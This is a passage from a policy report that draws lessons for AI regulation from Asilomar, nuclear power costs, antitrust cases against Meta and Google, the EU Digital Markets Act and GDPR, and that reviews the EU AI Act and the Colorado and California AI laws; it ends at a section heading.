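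The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment ranged from EK1 to EK3 and relied on bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. At EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to keep the inserted DNA alive in the wild. The guidelines required higher levels for riskier experiments and banned a few experiments outright. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only the lowest level or were exempt.

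The conference came seven months after the letter, and the guidelines came sixteen months after that. Researchers used the time to classify experiments and breed weaker bacteria. Containment then let them test the danger directly. Government scientists, for example, put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria inside a high-containment laboratory and fed the bacteria to mice, which didn't become infected.

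Most of the experiments were probably never likely to cause the feared harm. The tests support this, and so do the decades after the NIH relaxed its rules, when scientists did vastly more of this work without causing any known epidemic. The clean record under strict containment can't show it, because the containment might have been what prevented harm. If the hazard was close to zero from the start, there was little danger for the rules to avert or delay. Nobody could have known that in 1974, and two years of caution was a small sacrifice for finding out. But Asilomar is much better evidence that regulators can loosen early rules as they learn than that a pause can prevent a disaster.

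### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and several of their leaders had signed the letter. Most depended on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. There was also little money to be made yet. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said there had "as yet been no practical application" of the new techniques, though it expected many. Scientists who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but not a market. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the profit from racing was small, so even a modest fear of disaster could sustain restraint.

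Moving abroad would not have helped much either. Britain wrote its own guidelines, and in 1976 advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization compared them with the American ones and left each country to choose. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* adds that the liaison committee European research bodies set up in January 1977 included representatives from the NIH and Canada. No treaty required any of this. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later.

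Commercial rivalry soon followed. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year the NIH issued its guidelines. These bound researchers with NIH money but not private companies, which said they would follow them voluntarily. But by the time much money was at stake, the NIH was already loosening the rules, so the case doesn't show whether companies would have kept to a long and costly restriction.

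### What made American reactors expensive

American nuclear plants started in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars. Those started ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The Institute cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

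Some of these rules addressed dangers that regulators had missed. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault, and nobody wrote tornado requirements until a company applied to build where tornadoes were common. By then many plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign half-finished systems and sometimes tear out completed work, while thousands of workers waited and interest accumulated.

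This makes nuclear power an odd example of the drawbacks of early control. Many of the expensive rules came late, in the middle of a construction boom, which illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. The boom itself also caused problems. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, attributed many of the delays and overruns to the industry's explosive growth, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 2*. The commission's explanation of rising costs in 1973, reproduced in the society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, lists regulatory changes and licensing delays first, followed by late equipment, scarce skilled labour, falling productivity and inflation.

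Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tried to separate the causes. They estimated that costs across 107 American plants rose by 115% with each doubling of total capacity. Building the same design repeatedly didn't lower costs, which rose within all four of the standard reactor designs they examined. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

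For one common reactor design, researchers divided the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings, made up 72% of the increase. This share can't be attributed entirely to regulation, because indirect costs also rise when managers plan badly. In a survey of building workers from the period, about three-quarters of working hours were unproductive, mainly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded and crews got in each other's way. New rules and poor management each caused some of this disorder.

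Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate how much safety regulation raised costs only for the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Its construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and roughly 30% of the increase came from safety inspections and procedures that slowed work on site. The Institute for Progress mistakenly presents this 30% as a share of the whole plant's cost increase. The direct costs in the calculation were only 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. But 30% probably understates the effect of safety rules even for that building, since some of the redesign also had safety goals. The data also begin in 1976, after much of the surge in regulation.

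Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, comparing cost models of a well-run plant and a typical one, both entering service in 1987. The typical plant took 98 months to build instead of 72 and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. Their model attributes 40.6% of the difference to designers and managers and 22.2% to the regulator. This split is sensitive to assumptions, including one that the regulator caused all the rework from unfinished designs. Both plants also faced the rules of the 1980s, so the comparison can't show how much those rules added to the cost of each.

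The gap between those two plants does show that competent builders could save a lot of money under strict rules. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* reports that one real plant, St. Lucie-2 in Florida, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, while ten others from the period cost between $6,000 and $11,000.

### The dispute over other countries

Reactor costs did not soar in every country that imposed safety rules, which suggests that such rules do not inevitably make reactors unaffordable. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus studied the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of their results, reports that costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and fell steadily in South Korea. Nordhaus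 concluded in the institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that policies and institutions drive costs more than the technology does. The institute is a think tank that favours nuclear power, and Lovering and Nordhaus both worked there.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* that the original paper's figures were "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. They also noted that South Korea was the only country with falling costs in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility and had not been independently audited. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues added in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that interest averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% went over budget, and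 the median overrun was 65%.

In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016), Lovering replied that financing differs so much between countries that including it would obscure the trend, and that American costs rose even after correcting for longer construction. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) also objects that the critics confused rising costs with overruns. That is a fair point, because every plant can exceed its budget while costs stay level from one plant to the next. Lovering had no comparable answer on the Korean data, and those data shouldn't carry much weight. The claim that the American increase was unusually steep doesn't depend on them.

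Lovering's explanation is that the United States never settled on a standard reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, engineers had to improvise safety fixes for each plant. After the much worse Chernobyl disaster of 1986, French engineers could apply fewer fixes across many similar plants. Koomey and colleagues agree that Three Mile Island raised costs through regulation, but point out that 40% of American cancellations came before it. Regulation was therefore a large cause of the cost increase, particularly in the 1970s, but no study has isolated its share.

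### Air pollution against accidents

When utilities didn't build reactors, many burned coal or gas instead, and the pollution shortened people's lives. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* describes an estimate by economists who extended the trend in plant construction from before Chernobyl. They found that 38 years after the accident, the world had 389 fewer plants than the trend implied. Using the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index to convert the extra pollution into lost life expectancy, they estimated that democratic countries lost 318 million years of life, or about 800,000 for each missing plant. The United States accounted for 141 million of those years.

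The American figure looks too high. No American reactor had started construction since 1978, so Chernobyl can't have caused most of the slowdown there. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. As a rough check, even 9,000 deaths a year, at ten lost years each, would come to only 3.4 million years of life over 38 years, about a fortieth of 141 million. More than 104 reactors may have gone unbuilt, and older coal plants were dirtier, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

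Building more reactors would also have raised the risk of another accident like Fukushima, the 2011 meltdowns in Japan that cost an estimated $166 billion. Gilbert and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of 216 nuclear accidents and incidents that put the chance of an accident at least that large at 50% every 60 to 150 years. The analysis implies about 400 reactors worldwide, so 389 more would have roughly doubled the number. Running the additional reactors for 38 years would have added a 16–36% chance of another such accident, with expected damage of $29–73 billion.

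Dividing the damage by the years of life saved gives a price per year. The lower row below shows the result if looser rules had made every reactor, old and new, ten times as dangerous.

| Expected accident damage per year of life saved | If the estimate of 318 million years is right | If it is forty times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate as estimated | $90–230 | $3,700–9,200 |
| Ten times that rate | $1,700–4,400 | $70,000–174,000 |

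More reactors under the existing rules would have been good value even on the lower estimate of lives saved. The bottom right-hand cell is the only one where the price approaches what rich countries spend on medicine to save a year of life. It is harder to say whether looser rules would have been worthwhile, because nobody knows how much the existing rules reduced the accident rate, and the calculation ignores the construction costs they added.

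The economists blamed Chernobyl for the lost plants, so their figure of 318 million years is also an estimate of the harm done by an accident. After Chernobyl, Italians voted in a 1987 referendum that led the country to close its existing plants and ban new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A rule that prevents one notorious accident may preserve more of a technology's benefits than the rule itself prevents.

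### What carries over to AI companies

Like the biologists of 1974, the frontier developers are few enough to meet in one room. But the biologists' main funder could enforce the rules by withdrawing grants, whereas frontier AI depends on money from investors and customers, who want speed. Anthropic must pay many of its computing bills even if it pauses. When AI companies paused voluntarily in 2026, they faced commercial pressure that Berg and his colleagues never did.

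A regulator could also apply graded containment to AI, matching safeguards to a model's tested abilities and relaxing them when tests show they are unnecessary. But a biologist could do all the work inside a sealed laboratory and still publish the results, while an AI company earns most of its money by letting customers use its models. Strict containment means giving up sales, so the company has a much stronger reason than the biologist did to argue that the danger is small.

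The most useful lesson from nuclear power is that rules raised costs most when they changed during construction and every plant needed its own fix. AI developers can often change software without rebuilding anything physical, which should make late corrections cheaper. That advantage shrinks if a new rule affects a data centre or forces a company to repeat months of training. Agreeing on standard tests before companies commit their money would avoid some of the added costs that American nuclear plants faced.

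South Korea's apparent success is a less comfortable precedent for AI because a single utility owns, designs and builds all the country's reactors. The Breakthrough Institute counts single developers and stable regulation among the things that keep costs down. That may be a sensible way to build power stations, but a single company with all the advanced AI would greatly increase the danger of unchecked power. High compliance costs could also push the AI industry toward a single company, because a company with Anthropic's revenue could pay them more easily than its smaller rivals.

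The nuclear accident statistics apply least to AI. The world survives each reactor accident and engineers learn from it, so rules that only make such accidents less frequent do a lot of good. Rules that only made either of the AI catastrophes less likely would merely delay it. Regulators would also have to write those rules without a record comparable to the 216 nuclear accidents and incidents.

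## Dominant internet platforms: late antitrust cases and early conduct rules

With internet platforms, governments worried more about market concentration than accidents. Meta, which owns Facebook, increased its advertising revenue from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. Anthropic has grown even faster. American enforcers waited to sue until they believed they could prove that a platform was a monopoly. The European Union began the same way but later wrote rules that bind the largest platforms whether or not anyone has proved harm.

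### The case against Meta

Facebook, now called Meta, bought the photo app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, approved both purchases, but in December 2020 it sued Facebook. It claimed that the company had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had kept it by buying the companies most likely to threaten it.

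Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's first complaint against Meta in 2021 because the agency had not supported its claim that Meta had a monopoly. He let an amended complaint proceed in 2022 and held a trial of more than six weeks in spring 2025. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025).

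Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly in 2025. The FTC had sued under a provision that lets it seek a court order against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and a company breaks the law on monopolisation only if it has monopoly power and maintains that power by unfair means. The agency argued that an old violation should count if it was still harming competition. Boasberg said that this might be sensible, but that Congress had not passed such a law.

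By 2025 the market was very different. TikTok, which had reached the United States only in 2018, had more than 170 million monthly American users at the start of 2025. Meta had filled its apps with the same kind of short recommended videos. Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. The FTC still argued that the market contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Boasberg considered what users did when an app became unavailable, as when India banned TikTok or when Meta's apps went down in 2021, and concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market too.

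With TikTok and YouTube both included, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent on these apps. Leaving out YouTube raised Meta's share to 54%, down from about 58% in 2022. American courts rarely find monopoly power when a company's market share is below about 70%, so Meta won either way.

People who distrust intervention can argue that waiting worked, since a rival that hardly anyone foresaw in 2012 weakened Meta before a court could. But Boasberg left open whether Meta had been a monopoly earlier. If it had been, the ruling provides no remedy for those years, and a defendant under this rule benefits from prolonging a case. His opinions of 2021 and 2022 did not mention TikTok. An AI case would probably become outdated even faster, given that OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places in revenue within a year.

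The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). The FTC argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly when the agency sued, and more than two dozen state attorneys general support it (Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). An FTC victory would stop companies from winning merely because the market changed during the lawsuit, but it would leave open how to separate businesses that have shared an owner for more than a decade.

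### The case against Google

Google's opponents proved in court that it had a monopoly. For more than a decade, Google paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default on their products. Its share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, when it was nearly 95% on mobile devices. About half of all searches went through the defaults covered by these contracts, and another fifth went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves. Rivals could compete easily only for the remaining 30% or so. Search engines improve with data from more searches, so each year that the contracts kept rivals out made Google harder to catch.

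The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. The trial began in September 2023, according to the Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had broken the law to keep its monopoly. He set out the remedies on 2 September 2025 in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

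Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI app, Gemini. He refused to ban payments for default placement, because losing that money could cripple some of the companies that receive it, but Google cannot make its payments conditional on keeping its products on a device for more than a year at a time. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on user behavior, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome.

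Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed the case halfway through. At the first trial, no witness described it as a near-term threat to search engines. At the hearing on remedies, the first witness made it a central topic. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. He thought that AI companies, unlike the existing search engines, had a chance of competing to become Apple's default.

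Google objected that nobody had accused it of monopolising AI. Mehta cited an earlier case against Microsoft, in which a court had extended its order to new technologies that might weaken the monopoly. He rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify for Google's data. His order is partly an early rule, because it restricts Google in a market where no court has found it dominant. But Mehta refused the plaintiffs' request that Google notify them of certain investments, because the requirement had no connection with what Google had done wrong. His order therefore does not cover Google's stake in Anthropic.

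The Reason Foundation, which generally opposes such intervention, thinks the arrival of AI during the case shows the limits of antitrust in fast-moving markets. Mehta was less sure that AI had restored competition in search. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without gaining market share that he could see, and Neeva, a search company built on AI, had left the market because it could not get enough distribution. Rivals and academics complain that his "relatively modest remedies" leave Google able to dominate both search and AI, according to Koenig (2026), in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*. Both complaints could be right, since a court can act too slowly to repair the search market and still be too cautious to protect competition in AI.

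The Google search case is on appeal, and the court will hear arguments in January 2027. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the court to consider banning default payments (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). In its final brief in October, Google argued that it had earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The details of the remedies are also in dispute. In November a technical committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results while Google blocked them from "grounding", which means using the results to support a chatbot's answers (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Grounding is probably a large part of why a chatbot company would want the results.

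### The Digital Markets Act

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own case in 2010 because Google displayed its own services above rivals' services. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court later upheld the decision. According to *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026), legislators banned this practice, called self-preferencing, in the Digital Markets Act of 2022.

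The Act applies to "gatekeepers", and mostly identifies them by size. It lists types of service, including search engines, app stores, social networks, browsers and cloud computing. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes these tests:

- It has had EU sales of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
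- It offers the same listed service in at least three EU countries.
- That service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

The Commission does not have to define a market, prove a monopoly or show harm, which were questions that took up much of the American trials. A company may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may, after an investigation, designate a company that falls below the thresholds.

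In September 2023 the European Commission named the first six gatekeepers, including Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and gave them six months to comply. European law therefore restricts TikTok as a gatekeeper's service, though an American judge credited the app with ending any monopoly Meta might have had. ByteDance objected that it was a challenger, but lost in court. A size test is quick partly because regulators don't have to determine which large company is threatening which.

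Gatekeepers must let users remove preinstalled apps and take their data elsewhere. They may not combine personal data from different services without consent. They also have to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside the app store. The European Commission found in July 2026 that Google had broken this last duty and the ban on favoring its own services. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) lists Google's shopping, flight, train and lodging services among those that received better treatment.

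| Case | Conduct in dispute | Case opened | First decision on a remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC against Meta | Purchases in 2012 and 2014 | December 2020 | November 2025 (none) | 4 years 11 months |
| United States against Google | Default deals over more than a decade | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| EU competition case against Google | Self-preferencing in search | 2010 | 2017 | About 7 years |
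| Digital Markets Act case against Google | Self-preferencing in search | March 2024 | July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |

The early rule was much faster, but these times leave out the years before anyone opened a case. Meta's victory came 13 years after it bought Instagram, and Mehta's remedies came 16 years after Google's share had already reached 80%. The last two rows are also a warning, because they concern much the same behaviour by Google. The Commission was still telling Google to stop 16 years after its first case, even with a specific ban in force.

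Society could survive these delays because Google and Meta remained answerable to courts throughout. Even so, a remedy against an ordinary monopoly can end up only delaying the problem. Mehta's order lasts six years, and if Google still has its data advantage when the order ends, its dominance may return. The European duties, by contrast, continue for as long as a company is a gatekeeper.

The fines have been small. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaches (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s*), and later fined Google €890 million. Meta's fine equalled about half a day of its 2024 advertising revenue. Fines like these would barely deter the developers in Han and colleagues' race model. The Commission can also impose stronger penalties. Google had 60 days to comply or risk repeated penalties of up to 5%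 of its worldwide turnover (IT-Online, *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe*, 2026).

Companies have changed their behaviour somewhat. Google has revised its terms for app developers and is testing new ways to display hotels, flights and shopping. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said that compliance meant removing instant prices and availability that Europeans love, as well as safety protections in its app store (Mint, *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but users are worse off when a useful feature disappears. Some duties may achieve very little. European regulators made Meta offer versions of its apps without advertisements, but fewer than 0.01% of users took the offer, according to Boasberg's opinion. These versions cost up to €7.99 a month, which many users may have found too expensive.

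American pressure could weaken enforcement further. Kirkwood cites a report that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the Act for "90% of the problems" in trade negotiations with the EU. Other reports suggested that the Commission had delayed the Google decision because it feared Donald Trump's reaction, though EU officials denied that trade tensions had affected the timing.

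### AI and cloud services under the Act

The Act's list of services does not mention generative AI, but the Act does cover AI inside a listed service. The Commission is discussing with Google how the July decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into its search engine. A separate chatbot is harder to cover. It might count as a search engine or a virtual assistant, which are both listed, but someone would have to argue this while the product kept changing.

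The Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing, and most AI companies rent their computing power from cloud providers. In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure are gatekeepers, although neither met the numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The user threshold suits a social network with millions of members better than a service whose customers are mostly businesses. To cover cloud computing, the Commission had to return to the slower method of judging a company's importance.

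It opened that investigation in November 2025 and had planned a final decision for November 2026. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* suggests the decision may come around the new year. The two providers would then have six months to make their services work with others and to stop locking customers in. Even an early rule that depends on this kind of investigation may take effect more than a year and a half after the investigation opens.

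### When early rules help the largest companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It requires organisations to have a lawful reason for collecting personal data, and violations can lead to large fines. Unlike the Digital Markets Act, it has no size threshold, so it applies to a two-person app company as well as to Google. Economists have used its sudden start to study how such a rule affects competition.

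*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. In its model of demand and entry, the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

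A count of apps can exaggerate the loss, because many apps have hardly any users and some of those that left may have been misusing data. The researchers respond that nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a fall in new arrivals also removes some future successes. This is the argument about unseen benefits, and the study adds an estimate of the loss. That estimate, a third, is less certain than the counts because it depends on the model and on the low rate of entry continuing, and the data end about a year and a half after the law took effect. Developers sell most apps worldwide, so the researchers also lacked a clean comparison group that the law did not affect. The estimate also excludes the value of better privacy.

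*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, their use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. A website that fears a fine has good reason to favour well-known suppliers with large legal departments when deciding which to keep.

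By the end of 2018, the overall use of suppliers and their concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. This makes the recovery an awkward defence of the law, since advertising is where companies had most reason to expect enforcement.

These findings are a reason to worry about AI rules that cost every developer about the same. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by putting the heaviest duties on the largest models, as the EU AI Act does. Size thresholds make sense in competition rules because small companies rarely dominate a market. They are riskier in safety rules because a small company that copies or improves a powerful model may be as dangerous as the company that made it.

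### Who controls the supply of AI

AI chips are the most concentrated part of the industry. Industry estimates from 2024 and 2025 usually put Nvidia's share of the market at 80% or more, although Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

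Cloud computing is less concentrated than the chip market. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS had 28% of the world market, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to Statista figures in UA.News' *EU prepares to designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*. In Europe, TechRadar gives AWS 30% and Azure 25%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of all the companies' market shares, and under American merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. The three largest cloud providers contribute 1,421 worldwide, and the smaller ones probably add little. An 80% share of the chip market contributes 6,400 by itself. The cloud figures include ordinary storage and office software as well as AI, so they are weak evidence of who controls the computing power for training large models.

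Several companies still compete to make the best models, and customers switch between them. But Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which supply chips or computing power, have all invested in Anthropic. A new model developer might therefore have to buy chips and rent computing power from companies that profit when its rival does well.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggest treating parts of this supply chain more like a utility. Their proposals include separating businesses at different layers, requiring suppliers to serve all customers on fair terms, and building publicly owned computing capacity. The EU has already taken a smaller step with its Data Act, which from January 2027 bans the fees that cloud providers charge customers who leave. Mehta's order also helps keep the AI market open by stopping Google from using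 its payments to shut other chatbots out of phones and browsers.

All of these measures would help new developers, which reduces caution in most of the race models. Some AI companies instead want an exemption from competition law that would let them agree to slow down together. Breaking up the chip market could also make a legal limit on the speed of AI development harder to enforce, an effect that antitrust authorities would not normally consider. A government that wants to limit how much computing power goes into a model can inspect a handful of suppliers far more easily than hundreds.

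## AI laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union and several American states have also written early rules for AI. Some regulate uses that can be unfair to individuals, such as screening job applications. Others regulate the most powerful models, whatever people use them for, because lawmakers feared a catastrophe. Politicians weakened, postponed or vetoed many of these rules before any company had to follow them, and few of the remaining rules would let anyone stop a dangerous model.

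### The European AI Act

The longest part of the EU's AI Act of 2024 concerns "high-risk" uses of AI. These include its use in hiring, lending, school admissions and policing, and as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Suppliers have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. National authorities can order systems that break the rules to be taken off the market.

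The original Act gave companies until August 2026 to meet these duties, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

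The case for waiting was sensible. American nuclear builders suffered most when rules changed halfway through construction, and a company that sets up its compliance before the standards exist may have to redo the work. But for sixteen more months, a faulty hiring system can turn people away without anyone having been required to check it. The delay has little effect on the risk of either catastrophe, because these duties depend on what a system is used for rather than how capable it is.

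A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add a model below that line if it is comparably capable, and a maker can try to show that a model above it poses no such risk. Makers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. Makers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

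The Act sets no fixed deadline for incident reports. A voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone under this chapter. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if those are not enough, to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the maker to reduce that risk. It can also tell the maker to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If the maker refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,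 whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

A withdrawal covers only the EU market and can't delete stolen copies. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. An accident that began in an American data centre could also harm people in Europe. The threat of withdrawal can still make models safer outside Europe, because a company that expects to lose its European customers has a reason to fix a model before releasing it anywhere.

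### Colorado's act, replaced before it began

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. It covered companies that made or used AI to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the software from discriminating. Companies that used such systems would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's likely effects.

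Governor Jared Polis asked the legislature to reconsider the act when he signed it. Legislators first delayed its start from February to June 2026. After more deadlock, they adopted a plan from a working group that Polis had convened. On 14 May 2026 he signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which delayed the start again to January 2027.

The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessments, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). A company must instead tell people beforehand that an automated system will influence the decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's part in it. People can also ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a human with real authority review the result, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s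 SB 26-189* (2026). Each violation carries a fine of up to $20,000.

Colorado legislators narrowed the state's AI law mainly because businesses complained about the burden of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* (2026). Lawsuits from Musk's AI company, xAI, and the federal Justice Department added pressure, and the state rewrote the law before any judge had ruled. The milder version is still in doubt, because the state won't enforce it until it has written detailed rules and the constitutional litigation is over.

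The complaint about cost may have been right, but no company ever had to comply with the 2024 act, so nobody could measure its cost or how much discrimination it prevented. The replacement isn't lighter for every company, because it drops the old act's exemption for small businesses and its protection for companies that follow a recognised standard for managing AI risk.

Colorado's legislators removed the duties in their AI law to look for harm in advance and kept the duties to tell people about a decision. The law was never aimed at preventing a catastrophe, but California and New York made much the same choice about frontier models.

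### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut down every copy of the model under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

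The state's attorney general could have sued over a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and asked the court for an order as well as damages. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. In Han and colleagues' terms, a court order against release would have put the prize at risk, which a fine seldom does.

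OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After legislators softened it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

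The point about small models is good, but it probably wasn't decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The big difference is that SB 53 has no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and a maximum fine of $1 million.

### Three states with almost the same law

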